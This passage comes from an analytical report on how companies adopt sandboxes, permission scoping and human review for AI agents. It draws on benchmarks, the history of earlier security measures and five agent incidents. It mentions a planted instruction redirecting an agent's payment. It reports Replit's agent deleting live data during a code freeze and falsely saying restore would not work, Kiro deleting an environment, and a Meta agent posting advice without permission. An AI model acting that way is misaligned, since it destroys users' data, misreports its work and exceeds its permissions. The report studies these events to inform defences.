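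The container caused negligible delay. Across five servers and two operating systems, it added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to start-up, excluding package installation. After that, it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.3 on Linux. It stopped attacks that needed a forbidden file or address. It could not stop a planted instruction from sending a cryptocurrency payment to the wrong recipient, because the payment tool was allowed to make payments.

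Writing the lists took more effort. Two of the researchers each spent 8 hours writing lists for 24 servers, or 20 minutes per server. An AI system wrote two lists for each of 296 servers, using a different vocabulary for each list, for $99.25, or about 17 cents per list.

The AI's lists agreed with the researchers' on 96.5% of the individual capabilities, but only 28 of the 48 lists matched completely. Most of the errors (23 of 29) were capabilities the AI had left out, so some of a company's tools would fail if it used the lists unchanged. Bühler and colleagues also asked the developers of 96 servers to check the AI's lists. Of the 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the list, but 71 never replied, so companies probably cannot rely on the makers of their tools to keep such lists correct.

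The general capabilities also restrict very little on their own, because 83% of the 296 servers needed to connect to the internet and 74% needed to read files. Most of the protection comes from naming the exact addresses and folders, and the 20 minutes do not include that work. When the folders change between runs, the user has to consent each time, which brings back the approval requests that isolation can remove.

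The 320-second task allows a rough estimate of the total added time. Suppose the agent uses five tool servers, and someone spends 20 minutes on each server's permissions four times a year. This takes 400 minutes a year, or 2.4 seconds per task if the agent completes 10,000 tasks. If missing access then stops 5% of tasks for 15 minutes each, scoping adds another 45 seconds of staff time per task, the same amount as isolation.

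Strict scoping may therefore be about as burdensome to run as isolation, and for the same reason. Loose scoping adds little burden because it blocks almost nothing. This is consistent with the low rate of strict scoping in the surveys.

A company can also avoid the 45 seconds at any time by granting broader access, which explains why permissions tend to widen. When an agent lacks access it needs, a task fails and somebody asks for the access that day, but unneeded access causes no failure, so nobody asks to have it removed. Only a regular review would catch it, and someone has to find out what the agent still uses before removing anything. The organizations in the EMA survey that granted broad standing access relied on such reviews.

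Bühler and colleagues measured speed and blocked attacks, but not how many ordinary tasks an agent still completes under narrow permissions. It would be fairly simple to run the same agent on the same tasks with broad access, with the researchers' lists and with the AI's lists, and count the failures. The result would replace the 5% in the example, which is a guess for both safeguards.

### Integration work

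There is no reliable estimate of what integration work costs, and little published research that could replace the invented $150,000 a year in the earlier worked example. Pirch and colleagues found that running agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. They also describe adding security to an existing agent as difficult and error-prone, but did not record how many hours any of this took.

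The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out and left only the code that the agent runs inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the tool servers installed on the user's computer, because updates to the virtual machine had been breaking them and some needed to reach other programs on the computer, such as databases.

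Corporate customers then reported that the security software many companies use to monitor every program on an employee's computer could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Speed tests would not have revealed this problem. Anthropic now lets administrators export a record of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring. A security team may therefore have to give up some monitoring to get isolation, and a team that must prove to an auditor that it monitors every computer might refuse.

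Anthropic could spread the cost of these changes over all of Cowork's customers, whereas a company that builds its own sandbox has to find and fix such problems for only a handful of agents. Companies could measure this work from their own records by counting the hours each team spent before the first isolated agent went into use, and the later requests for exceptions.

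## How earlier security measures spread or failed to spread

Few companies have recorded how much work it takes to isolate an agent, but much of the record of how companies adopted or ignored other security measures over the past few decades is public. That record can help test explanations for the gap in adoption between scoping and isolation. Almost nobody used some of the older measures even though they were free, while one form of isolation reached nearly all desktop users of Google Chrome despite its measured overhead.

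### Ordinary companies and ordinary controls

The surveys of agent safeguards depend on companies that chose to take part, whereas the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) draws a random sample for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The survey covers 2,112 businesses, and DSIT puts the margin of error for the whole sample at no more than 2.6 percentage points. Each business reports which of 15 rules or controls it has in place.

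| Control | All businesses, previous year | All businesses, latest | Large businesses, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict administrator and access rights | 68% | 73% | 96% |
| Require two-factor login (a password plus a second proof, such as a code) | 40% | 47% | 90% |
| Separate Wi-Fi for staff and visitors | 33% | 38% | 85% |

Restricting rights is a form of scoping, and a separate Wi-Fi network is a simple form of isolation, since it keeps a visitor's infected laptop away from the staff's computers. Their adoption rates differ by 35 points. In VentureBeat's two pooled survey waves, the rates for enforcing agents' permissions and isolating the riskiest agents differed by 33 points. The two gaps are so close partly by luck, because the questions are so different, but the similarity suggests that the gap existed before AI agents.

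Among large businesses, the difference shrinks to 11 points. Most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, and many of them presumably have no visitors who need Wi-Fi. Large businesses usually need both controls and have both. Similarly, if many companies skip isolation because they run only chatbots, the gap for agents should narrow as more companies use agents that run code. But in VentureBeat's June survey, larger companies isolated their agents less often than smaller ones, so size does not seem to help with agents as it does with Wi-Fi. One reason could be that a separate Wi-Fi network takes a few minutes to set up on most routers and rarely needs changing.

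In the rest of the list, too, controls that come with a product are more common than those that take continuing work. Up-to-date malware protection, which Windows includes, is the most common at 81%. The least common are monitoring user activity (33%) and a policy of applying security updates within 14 days (34%).

In 2024, 84% of EU businesses required strong passwords and 65% had network access control, according to EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024). Network access control is closer to scoping than to isolation, because it limits which people and devices can join a network but does not necessarily divide the network into parts.

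All these figures are self-reported, and DSIT warns that companies may give answers that make them look good. The survey also covered only 155 large businesses. The share of them with separate Wi-Fi fell from 93% to 85% in a year, which is statistically significant but hard to explain.

### Measures that depend on other adopters

Some security measures do little for the first company that adopts them. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model this problem. Let x be the fraction of users who have adopted a measure, B(x) the benefit to each of them, and c the cost of adopting. A user adopts once B(x) is greater than c. One formula they use for the benefit is

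B(x) = ln(1 + Q × x), where Q = e^M − 1

and M is the benefit when everyone has adopted. Suppose M is 3 and the cost is 2. Everyone would be better off if all of them adopted, but nobody wants to go first, because the benefit exceeds the cost only after 33% have adopted. Past this tipping point, the measure spreads by itself. If the cost falls to 1, the tipping point falls to 9%, and if the cost falls to 0.1, it falls to about 0.6%.

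Ozment and Schechter describe six ways to get past the tipping point:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Require everyone to adopt | Fines for those who do not |
| Require some users to adopt | Visa and Mastercard made online shops encrypt their traffic |
| Bundle the measure with something else | Engineers included IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic, in a new version of the Internet Protocol |
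| Start inside one organization | Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices |
| Adopt as a group | A coalition large enough to pass the tipping point together |
| Lower the cost | Tax breaks, or shared spending on cheaper technology |

SSH, a program for controlling a server from another computer, replaced older programs that sent passwords unprotected. Its commands worked almost the same way, and a company that switched got nearly the full benefit at once, whatever other companies did. Companies also adopted IPsec to encrypt connections between their office networks and staff working elsewhere. But this did not lead them to encrypt their traffic with one another, because a company's use of IPsec with its own staff gives outsiders no reason to adopt it.

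Isolating an agent, like adopting SSH, benefits an organization even if no others do the same. For example, a sandbox protects a retailer's support agent even if no other retailer has one. A lack of other adopters therefore cannot explain much of the gap in adoption, except inside companies whose agents share credentials.

### DNSSEC and the protection of internet routes

An organization that adopts DNSSEC gains little unless others adopt it too. The domain name system (DNS) gives computers the numerical address for a name such as example.com, and DNSSEC lets the owner of a name sign that information so that others can detect a forgery. The signature helps only if the visitor's internet provider or computer checks it. Ozment and Schechter report that in 2006 the chair of a DNS standards group saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for the registries that run domains such as .com, and that signing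 could double or triple the bandwidth they needed.

Eleven years later, little had changed. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Taejoong Chung and colleagues, 2017) found that only about 1% of .com, .net and .org names had signatures. Almost a third of the signed names lacked records needed to check their signatures. Among the servers that look up names for users, 82% requested signatures but only 12% checked them. By the mid-2020s, about 5% of .com names had a signature.

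More than half of Dutch .nl names were signed with DNSSEC, however, after the Dutch registry gave the companies that sell names a discount for each signed one. Because the technology is the same in both places and the price is different, the comparison suggests that a small discount for a few sellers can increase adoption more than advice to millions of owners. The Dutch registry also promoted DNSSEC in other ways, though, which may explain part of the difference.

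DNSSEC also causes visible failures. In January 2012, NASA made a mistake with its signatures, and customers of the internet provider Comcast, which checked them, could not reach nasa.gov. Some accused Comcast of blocking the site. *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018) attributes the slow spread of such measures partly to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare attacks are. If one lookup in a million is forged and one in 10,000 fails because of an error, about 99% of the failures are false alarms, so a provider that turns on checking will mostly get complaints.

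Route-origin validation has spread more widely. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and a false announcement can divert traffic. Under a system called RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with it. Doug Madory and Job Snijders reported in May 2024 that such records covered more than half of the routes in the older and larger of the internet's two address systems.

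RPKI records, too, are useful only if others check them. But regional registries let address holders create them through a website, and a few very large carriers can protect many smaller networks by rejecting false routes. Letting a record expire also does less damage. An expired RPKI record usually just leaves the route unprotected, whereas an expired DNSSEC signature makes the site unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell which of these advantages mattered most.

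Builders of agent sandboxes also have to choose whether commands should run when the sandbox cannot start. Claude Code runs them by default, much as networks usually still accept a route after its RPKI record expires. This default probably makes people more willing to switch the sandbox on.

### Encrypted web traffic

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and a certificate proves that the browser has reached the right site. When Ozment and Schechter wrote, a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Online shops had certificates because the card companies required them, but the practice had not spread beyond shops. There were fewer than 300,000 certificates in total, compared with 40 million registered .com names.

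In late 2015, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates, along with software that could obtain and renew them automatically. It had issued a million by March 2016 and was often issuing ten million a day by late 2025, according to Let's Encrypt (2025).

| Measure of HTTPS use | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page loads in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (around 2020) | Thompson and colleagues |
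| Traffic in Firefox | 39% (start of 2016) | About 80% (2025) | Willison |
| Home pages on mobile | 89% (2022) | 95.6% (2024) | HTTP Archive |
| Popular sites that responded to a crawl | 62,043 sites (2015) | 658,038 sites, or 80% (2026) | Report URI |

The Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the Firefox figures from a blog post by Willison (2025), and the crawl from Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*. The later figures range from 80% to 99%, partly because people spend most of their time on a few large sites that adopted HTTPS early.

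Free certificates were surely important to the spread of HTTPS. More than 60% of the sites that use encryption now get their certificates from Let's Encrypt, according to APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026), while HTTP Archive's *2025 Web Almanac* (2025) puts its share at 53% of mobile pages. But other things changed in the same years. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had made surveillance a public concern. Google ran a campaign to remove obstacles to HTTPS, described by Emily Schechter (2017), one of its product managers, in *Inside "MOAR TLS"*, and Chrome began to label unencrypted pages as "not secure". In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025), who heads the organization behind Let's Encrypt, says it cannot claim all the credit.

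Private sites, such as a company's internal pages or the settings page of a home router, offer a partial test of how much the price and difficulty of getting a certificate affect adoption. Free certificates are easy to get for public sites but not for private ones, because nobody owns an address like 192.168.0.1, which millions of home networks use. Thompson and colleagues report that HTTPS covers 84% of page loads in Chrome on Linux, but nearly 97% excluding private sites. People view both kinds of site in the same browser, so price and difficulty seem to matter a great deal. However, private sites are also harder to attack, which gives their owners less reason to use HTTPS.

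Companies that host websites for others did most of the work of spreading HTTPS. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* points out that individuals and small businesses mostly leave hosting to a provider. A provider that automated its certificates could therefore encrypt thousands of sites whose owners had never thought about encryption.

A few percent of page loads stayed unencrypted for years after 2020. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of these companies the change was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Similarly, 21 people in Prasakis's survey had never considered using a sandbox. Difficulty may be a smaller part of the explanation among those who have not adopted a measure than among those who have tried.

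Google dealt with these remaining sites by changing a default. Chrome had offered an optional warning before unencrypted connections since 2022. In April 2026, Google turned it on for over a billion users who had chosen stronger protection. In October, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that the warning was on by default for everyone, though only for public sites. In an earlier trial with a small share of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

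Ozment and Schechter can explain why Google waited to make warnings about unencrypted pages the default. Rejecting unprotected traffic cuts users off from every site that has not yet adopted protection. In 2015, a warning on each unencrypted page would have interrupted more than half of all page loads. By 2025, interruptions would be rare enough for Google to impose the warning on everyone, because free certificates and automation had already brought about most of the adoption of encryption.

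### Policies that exist but do little

A website can send browsers a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that can limit which scripts run on its pages. If an attacker inserts a script, for example in a comment, the browser should then refuse to run it. About 1,400 popular sites had a CSP in 2016. In June 2026, 170,057 had one, or 21% of those that responded to Report URI.

But 47% of these policies contain a setting called `unsafe-inline`, which permits scripts written directly into the page and so can let in scripts an attacker inserts. Site owners have reason to keep it, because before removing it someone must find every script their pages need, including those that advertisers and other outside companies supply, and a missed script breaks the page. The retailer would have the same difficulty listing every address its support agent needs.

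Report URI sells a service that helps with this work, and its figure may exaggerate the problem because, as HTTP Archive points out, browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` in some stricter policies. But many other policies do not control scripts. Five of the six most common policies on mobile pages in HTTP Archive's list only enforce encryption or control which sites may embed the page, and these five make up 54% of all mobile policies. They serve other valid purposes, but they would count as adoption in a survey.

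The stronger approach gives each permitted script a nonce, a random code that changes with every page load. Only 41,936 sites in Report URI's crawl use nonces, about 5% of those that responded. Roughly one site in five has a policy of some kind, so sites with any policy outnumber those with a strict one by perhaps four to one, although some sites limit scripts well by other means. For agents' permissions, 65% of companies told VentureBeat they enforced them, about twice the 34% in the EMA survey that decided on access as the agent acted. Researchers can see a public website's weak settings from outside, but they can't see those of a company's agents, so even more of the adoption reported in surveys of agent safeguards may be nominal.

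Outside requirements can also lead organizations to adopt a measure in name only. DMARC lets the owner of an email domain tell other mail systems how to treat messages that may be forged. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, but they accept one that only asks for reports. In Report URI's crawl, 51% of the sites with a record had this weakest kind. The requirement did not cause all of these records, since many are older, but it gave their owners no reason to adopt stricter ones.

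Security measures are not always adopted when they are free, either. Websites can protect their cookies, the small files that keep users logged in, by adding a prefix such as `__Host-` to the cookie's name, which is free and needs no new infrastructure. Of 314,878 sites that set cookies, 802 used that prefix. By contrast, 44% of the sites that responded already support a method of agreeing on encryption keys that should resist future quantum computers, mostly because Cloudflare and Google, which deliver many sites' pages, switched it on. Few site owners are likely to have asked for protection against computers that do not exist yet, so this is strong evidence that a default can cause adoption by itself.

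Report URI's counterexample, a 51% fall in the use of Extended Validation certificates, is less convincing. These certificates require the buyer to prove the company's legal identity, and Report URI attributes the fall to the manual work involved. But in 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing the company's name prominently beside the address, which was much of what buyers were paying for. The certificates might have declined even if renewing them had been effortless.

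### Two-factor login and the limits of staff effort

Two-factor login also spread when providers turned it on for users. In 2018, a Google engineer said that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. In 2021, Google enrolled more than 150 million people automatically, and later reported that the number of their accounts being broken into had halved. Microsoft began turning on two-factor login for new business customers in 2019. Automatic enrollment clearly explains adoption among the enrolled accounts, because their owners did not have to do anything.

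The effect of insurance is harder to establish. In DSIT's interviews, one charity said that without Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, "insurance will be prohibitively expensive". Other organizations wanted the certificate because clients asked for it. In a year, the share of small businesses with the certificate rose from 5% to 12%, and the share of large businesses rose from 21% to 35%.

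But businesses may be certifying controls they already have. The share of businesses with controls in all five areas the certificate covers hardly changed, from 21% to 24%, and only 5% of businesses hold the certificate. The rise in two-factor login came largely from businesses with fewer than ten employees, which are less likely to have insurance than somewhat larger ones. The settings of email and cloud services are therefore a more likely cause than insurers' demands, although the survey did not ask companies why they had adopted two-factor login. A requirement can also exclude some companies. One manufacturer told DSIT that its machines depended on old software that could not meet the standard.

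Two-factor login takes a little effort from every employee, and research suggests that people's willingness to make such effort runs out. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. Employees weighed the trouble a rule caused them against its benefits to themselves and the company. The researchers concluded that each person has a limited budget of effort for security and starts to evade rules once it is used up. The interviews cannot show how large this budget is or whether it is the same for everyone.

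*So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that ignoring security advice is often rational. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, advice that prevents it completely saves the average user about one second a day, and most advice takes far longer than that to follow.

The same reasoning applies to approval gates. A developer who reads 40 prompts from a coding agent each working day, for 10 seconds each, spends about 28 hours a year on them. If careless approval would harm the developer less than spending those hours, it makes sense for the developer to click through, even if the company could lose a fortune. This helps explain why developers who review code carefully still approve actions without looking. They may be saving their effort for the code, where colleagues will notice a mistake.

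A sandbox also uses up some of an employee's willingness to comply with security measures whenever it blocks something they need. Google tried to limit this effect in Chrome, which does not repeat its warning for an unencrypted site that the user visits regularly. Tools for isolating agents could try the same, for instance by remembering addresses that someone has already approved, though each remembered address weakens the isolation.

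### Network segmentation

Companies have long experience with network segmentation, which is very similar to isolating agents. It divides a company's network into parts so that an attacker who takes over one computer cannot easily reach the rest. Someone must find out which systems need to communicate, write rules that allow only those connections, and update the rules when the systems change. This usually involves several teams, and a mistake can stop an important system from working.

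Akamai's *The State of Segmentation 2023*, a survey of 1,200 people responsible for security or technology, found that 30% of organizations had segmented more than two of their critical areas, up from 25% two years earlier. Respondents most often named a lack of expertise and slower performance as obstacles, followed by compliance requirements. Akamai sells segmentation software, so it has an interest in showing that companies need help. Still, the 30% is close to the 24% of companies that isolate their riskiest agents in VentureBeat's pooled surveys, even though segmentation has had decades to spread.

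Unlike DNSSEC, segmentation protects a company even if no others adopt it. Its slow progress suggests that integration work and divided responsibility can hold back a measure even when the benefits go to the company that adopts it. These two obstacles almost always occur together, and Akamai's survey cannot separate their effects.

Under the card industry's security rules, a company that separates the systems handling card data from the rest has fewer systems to audit. This gives companies an extra reason to segment their networks, though the rules do not require it. An equivalent for agents would be a sandbox that reduces work a manager already pays for, such as reviewing approval requests, which fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code.

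### Site Isolation in Chrome

Isolation has also spread quickly. Browsers have long had rules that stop one website from reading another's data, but Chrome used to run pages from different sites in the same process, so a malicious page that exploited a flaw could sometimes get around the rules. Site Isolation puts each site in its own process, and the operating system keeps the processes apart. In 2018, Google switched it on for 99% of desktop Chrome users.

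Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, found that isolating sites increased memory use by 9% to 13% and slowed page loads by up to 2.25%. On phones, where memory was scarcer, Google at first isolated only sites where users entered passwords, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. Google still adopted isolation, but the overhead determined how much of it Google switched on.

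Hardly any users chose whether to have Site Isolation, so their preferences cannot explain its adoption. Google made the decision, had the engineers to carry it out, could test the change on part of its user base, and did not have to pay for the extra memory. Spectre, a processor flaw that could let a web page read data elsewhere in its process, made the need more urgent in January 2018. But Google's engineers had been working on Site Isolation for years by then, so Spectre probably affected when Google released it more than whether it did.

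Site Isolation shows that companies and people will accept isolation, even when it uses noticeably more computing resources, if a supplier has already done the work. This fits the cost explanation of the agent gap. It fits the divided-ownership explanation equally well, since one company was responsible for the whole browser. It counts against the idea that people resist isolation itself. Anthropic's use of virtual machines for Claude Code in its own cloud is a small, similar example.

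But Google could enforce the boundary between websites for everyone because the browser's rules already defined it and nearly every website respected it. Agents have no such common boundary. The retailer's support agent needs the customer database and the payment system, while a coding agent needs a code repository and a source of software packages. A supplier can ship a sandbox that blocks everything or allows a standard list of addresses, but only the customer knows what its own agent needs. A default sandbox could therefore give most companies some isolation, but many of these sandboxes would probably be as loose as the average Content Security Policy.

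### Which factors recur

| Measure | Adoption | Who switches it on | Protects a lone adopter? | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 80% of popular sites | Often the hosting provider | Partly | Browser warning |
| DNSSEC | About 5% of .com names | Domain owner or its provider | No | Site unreachable for some users |
| RPKI records | Over half of routes | Holder of the addresses | No | Some networks reject the route |
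| Content Security Policy | 21% of popular sites | Site owner | Yes | Part of a page stops working |
| Two-factor login | 47% of UK businesses | Employer, increasingly the provider | Yes | Employee locked out |
| Segmentation | 30% of organizations | Several teams in the company | Yes | Systems cannot communicate |
| Site Isolation | Nearly all desktop Chrome users | Browser maker | Yes | Some pages malfunction |

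A security measure may still not spread even if it benefits an organization that adopts it alone. Network segmentation and strict Content Security Policies do, yet they remain uncommon. Building on existing systems helped SSH and RPKI spread, since SSH kept familiar commands and address holders could manage RPKI through registries they already used. Outside requirements worked where someone could check compliance and cut off those who did not comply, as card companies could with online shops. Without that enforcement, requirements tended to produce certificates and records more than protection.

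The most widespread measures in the table are those that a provider can switch on for many users at once. Providers choose which measures to switch on, however, so this does not show that a default would make any measure succeed. They prefer measures that already require few resources and break little, and those might have spread anyway. For example, Google turned on Chrome's warning only after HTTPS covered nearly all page loads from public sites. Site Isolation and automatic enrolment in two-factor login are better evidence that defaults help measures spread, since Google accepted that both would burden its users.

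This history suggests that the adoption of agent safeguards depends more on suppliers than on advice, and that visible failures make both suppliers and customers hesitate. Clearer error messages would help sandboxes avoid some of the trouble that DNSSEC never overcame.

The slow spread of earlier security measures is also a reason not to read too much into the current figures. Web encryption was available in 1994, but twelve years later there was less than one certificate for every hundred .com names. Content Security Policy took a decade to reach a fifth of popular sites. Agents that can run code are only a few years old, and in DSIT's survey only 31% of UK businesses were using AI of any kind, adopting it or considering it. Of those businesses, 24% had security practices for AI's risks. By these standards, adoption has not been slow among the companies VentureBeat surveyed, 18% to 30% of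 which said they isolated their riskiest agents. The comparison makes their adoption look somewhat faster than it was, because containers and virtual machines were mature long before agents arrived, and VentureBeat's respondents were already interested in agent security.

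## What companies changed after agent incidents

If companies neglect isolation because they underestimate the danger, more of them should adopt it after an agent has caused harm. Five incidents at four companies between July 2025 and October 2026 provide a rough test. Replit and Binance announced new boundaries along with other measures. Amazon mainly added human review after both of its incidents. Press reports on Meta's incident mention a security review but no specific remedy.

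### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a platform where people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts after the investor Jason Lemkin had been working with it for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, but this was apparently only an instruction to the agent, with nothing to enforce it.

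Replit had backups, but the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work. He then recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025), so the lasting damage was small.

Replit's platform did not separate the development database, which programmers use for testing, from the production database, which holds the live data. The agent deleted production data while working in development. Within days, Replit began separating the two databases automatically "to prevent this categorically", in Masad's words, quoted by The Stack. It also improved its system for undoing changes and announced a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

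Separating the databases isolates the agent's working environment from the live data. Replit could introduce this quickly because it owned the platform and its customers did not have to build anything.

### Amazon's coding agent and the retail outages

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. That December, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour outage in a service that shows customers what they are spending. According to a Financial Times report summarized by Reuters, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon publicly blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. It also said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it.

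Amazon already had two safeguards. Kiro asks for authorization by default, and changes like these normally need a second person's approval. But employees told the Financial Times that AI tools received the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second approval in this incident or in another, smaller one. User error and AI error could both have contributed, though the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, presents this as a dispute over whether AI was at fault. An agent that works with an engineer's permissions inherits any mistake in them and may use them in ways the engineer would not.

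After the outage, AWS said it had added "numerous additional safeguards", but the only one it named was mandatory peer review for production access, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. At least publicly, Amazon responded to a permissions failure by requiring a second person's approval.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had several severe outages in a week. One six-hour outage stopped millions of customers from checking out or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. An internal briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a "trend of incidents" (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026).

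Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. According to Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers*, a spokesperson said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. On this account, Amazon lacked a way to contain mistakes, whether people or AI made them.

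Amazon's first response was again to add checks. A senior executive told staff that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, according to internal documents described by Fortune (2026). The exact rule is uncertain because Amazon says the Financial Times, which first reported on the briefing note, corrected some of its claims. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the temporary measures covered about 335 systems while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards, which could include technical limits on how far a mistake can spread.

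A company might make such a measure temporary because of the staff time it requires. If each of the 335 systems received ten AI-assisted changes a week, and a senior engineer spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 840 hours a week, or the full-time work of 21 engineers. The company could start the reviews the next day without building anything, but they would take up engineers' time for as long as they continued.

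### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyze the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. When the engineer followed its advice, large amounts of data became visible for more than two hours to staff who should not have had access. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the exposed information included users' data and that Meta confirmed the agent's guidance was faulty.

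Meta had rules about who could see the data, and the engineer evidently had the authority to change them. The agent must have had valid access to the forum, so an identity check would not have stopped it. An approval gate on the agent's posts or a second person's review of the engineer's change might have prevented the incident. A sandbox would have helped little, because the agent needed a connection to the forum and a person made the harmful change.

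### The Binance theft

The largest loss by far was at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it, and the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group. The hackers first took over one engineer's computer, then used an internal AI tool from there to gain control of two colleagues' machines. Nine days later, they withdrew the money using one colleague's computer and credentials stolen from the other, according to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026). Binance has described the tool only in general terms, and it may not have been a full agent.

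Binance had taken other security precautions. Its staff computers had security software, and only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets that hold the currency. When it detected an earlier compromise in June, it replaced the computer and changed the credentials. But nothing prevented someone who controlled one employee's computer from using the AI tool to reach others.

Binance also could not stop the theft quickly. An internal alert about large transfers led it to investigate and suspend withdrawals, but the thieves were still taking money nearly four hours after they began, according to *Binance*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets was frozen. Monitoring detected the theft, but the thieves still got away with more than half of the money.

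In its first report, five days after the theft, Binance said it had rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, withdrawn old credentials and improved its detection of unusual behaviour. At the end of November, co-chief executive Yi He said that Binance had loosened some permissions during that year's AI push and would now limit staff to the information their jobs required. The company was also setting up device sandboxes that could raise alerts and had invited three outside companies to audit it, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026).

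According to the same article, strict separation between departments had guided Binance's security since a breach in 2019. The company relaxed those restrictions seven years later, when they got in the way of a new technology. Precautions adopted after an incident may weaken over time, especially if people have to keep applying them.

In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance promised to cover all customers' losses. In the economic model, a company that bears the whole loss has the strongest reason to buy safeguards. Binance nevertheless loosened its permissions, which suggests that it misjudged the risk or thought faster work would be worth it.

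### Why isolation followed only two of the incidents

| Incident | Would isolating the agent have helped? | Main changes announced |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | Boundary around live data; planning-only mode |
| AWS, December 2025 | Only partly, if the agent's job was to change a live system | Peer review |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Not much, since an engineer acted on its advice | Temporary extra checks |
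| Meta, March 2026 | Not much, since an engineer acted on its advice | Security review |
| Binance, October 2026 | Probably, if it had cut the tool off from other staff's computers | Tighter access; detection; device sandboxes |

Replit and Binance were the two companies that announced some form of isolation, and it would clearly or probably have helped in both cases. These companies seem to have chosen remedies that fit what had just gone wrong. A sandbox would not have solved most of Amazon's problem, so its preference for human review is weak evidence that companies avoid isolation after an incident.

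Replit and Binance also had unusual reasons to act. Replit could change its own platform for every customer at once, and Binance had lost billions. A company with an ordinary budget and a smaller loss might have settled for review even when a boundary would have worked better. Binance's sandboxes are for company devices, and it is unclear how much they restrict the AI tool.

If companies respond mainly to the last incident, few will isolate their agents until they suffer an attack that isolation would have stopped. Many agent incidents are of kinds that isolation would not stop, such as an agent misusing access it needs for its job or a person trusting its bad advice. A company can go through several of these and add an approval gate after each one without having a reason to isolate its agents.

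Approval gates are also practical right after an incident, when managers want to show that they have acted. Amazon already had engineers who could review changes. But the December incident happened even though Kiro asks for authorization by default, and many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey approved actions without looking closely. A second reviewer may check more carefully because they aren't waiting for the agent to finish. That benefit will shrink if the same few engineers have to review hundreds of changes.

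### How incidents become public

None of these incidents became public just because a company wanted to share a lesson. Lemkin posted about the deletion himself, journalists obtained Amazon's internal documents and learned of Meta's incident, and Binance could hardly have hidden the $6.3 billion loss. In VentureBeat's June survey alone, about 19 companies reported a confirmed agent security incident, so most incidents probably never reach the news.

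Successful isolation is even less likely to make the news, because even the company may not notice that a sandbox has stopped an attack. Public incidents therefore come disproportionately from companies whose safeguards failed or were missing, and can't be used to measure how often isolation works.

Approval gates are also more likely to be announced, because a company can introduce a review rule in time for its first statement, while a sandbox may take months and never get a press release. Binance, for instance, did not mention its device sandboxes until almost four weeks after its first report. Amazon may have isolated some of its agents since March without announcing it.

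Almost everything known about the remedies comes from the companies themselves. Anyone with a Replit account could easily test the company's claim that it would prevent such deletions "categorically" by asking the agent to change live data from the development environment. Outsiders cannot test Amazon's peer review or Binance's new access controls in the same way. The audits Binance has ordered could help if it publishes the results.

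### Fewer companies plan to drop human review

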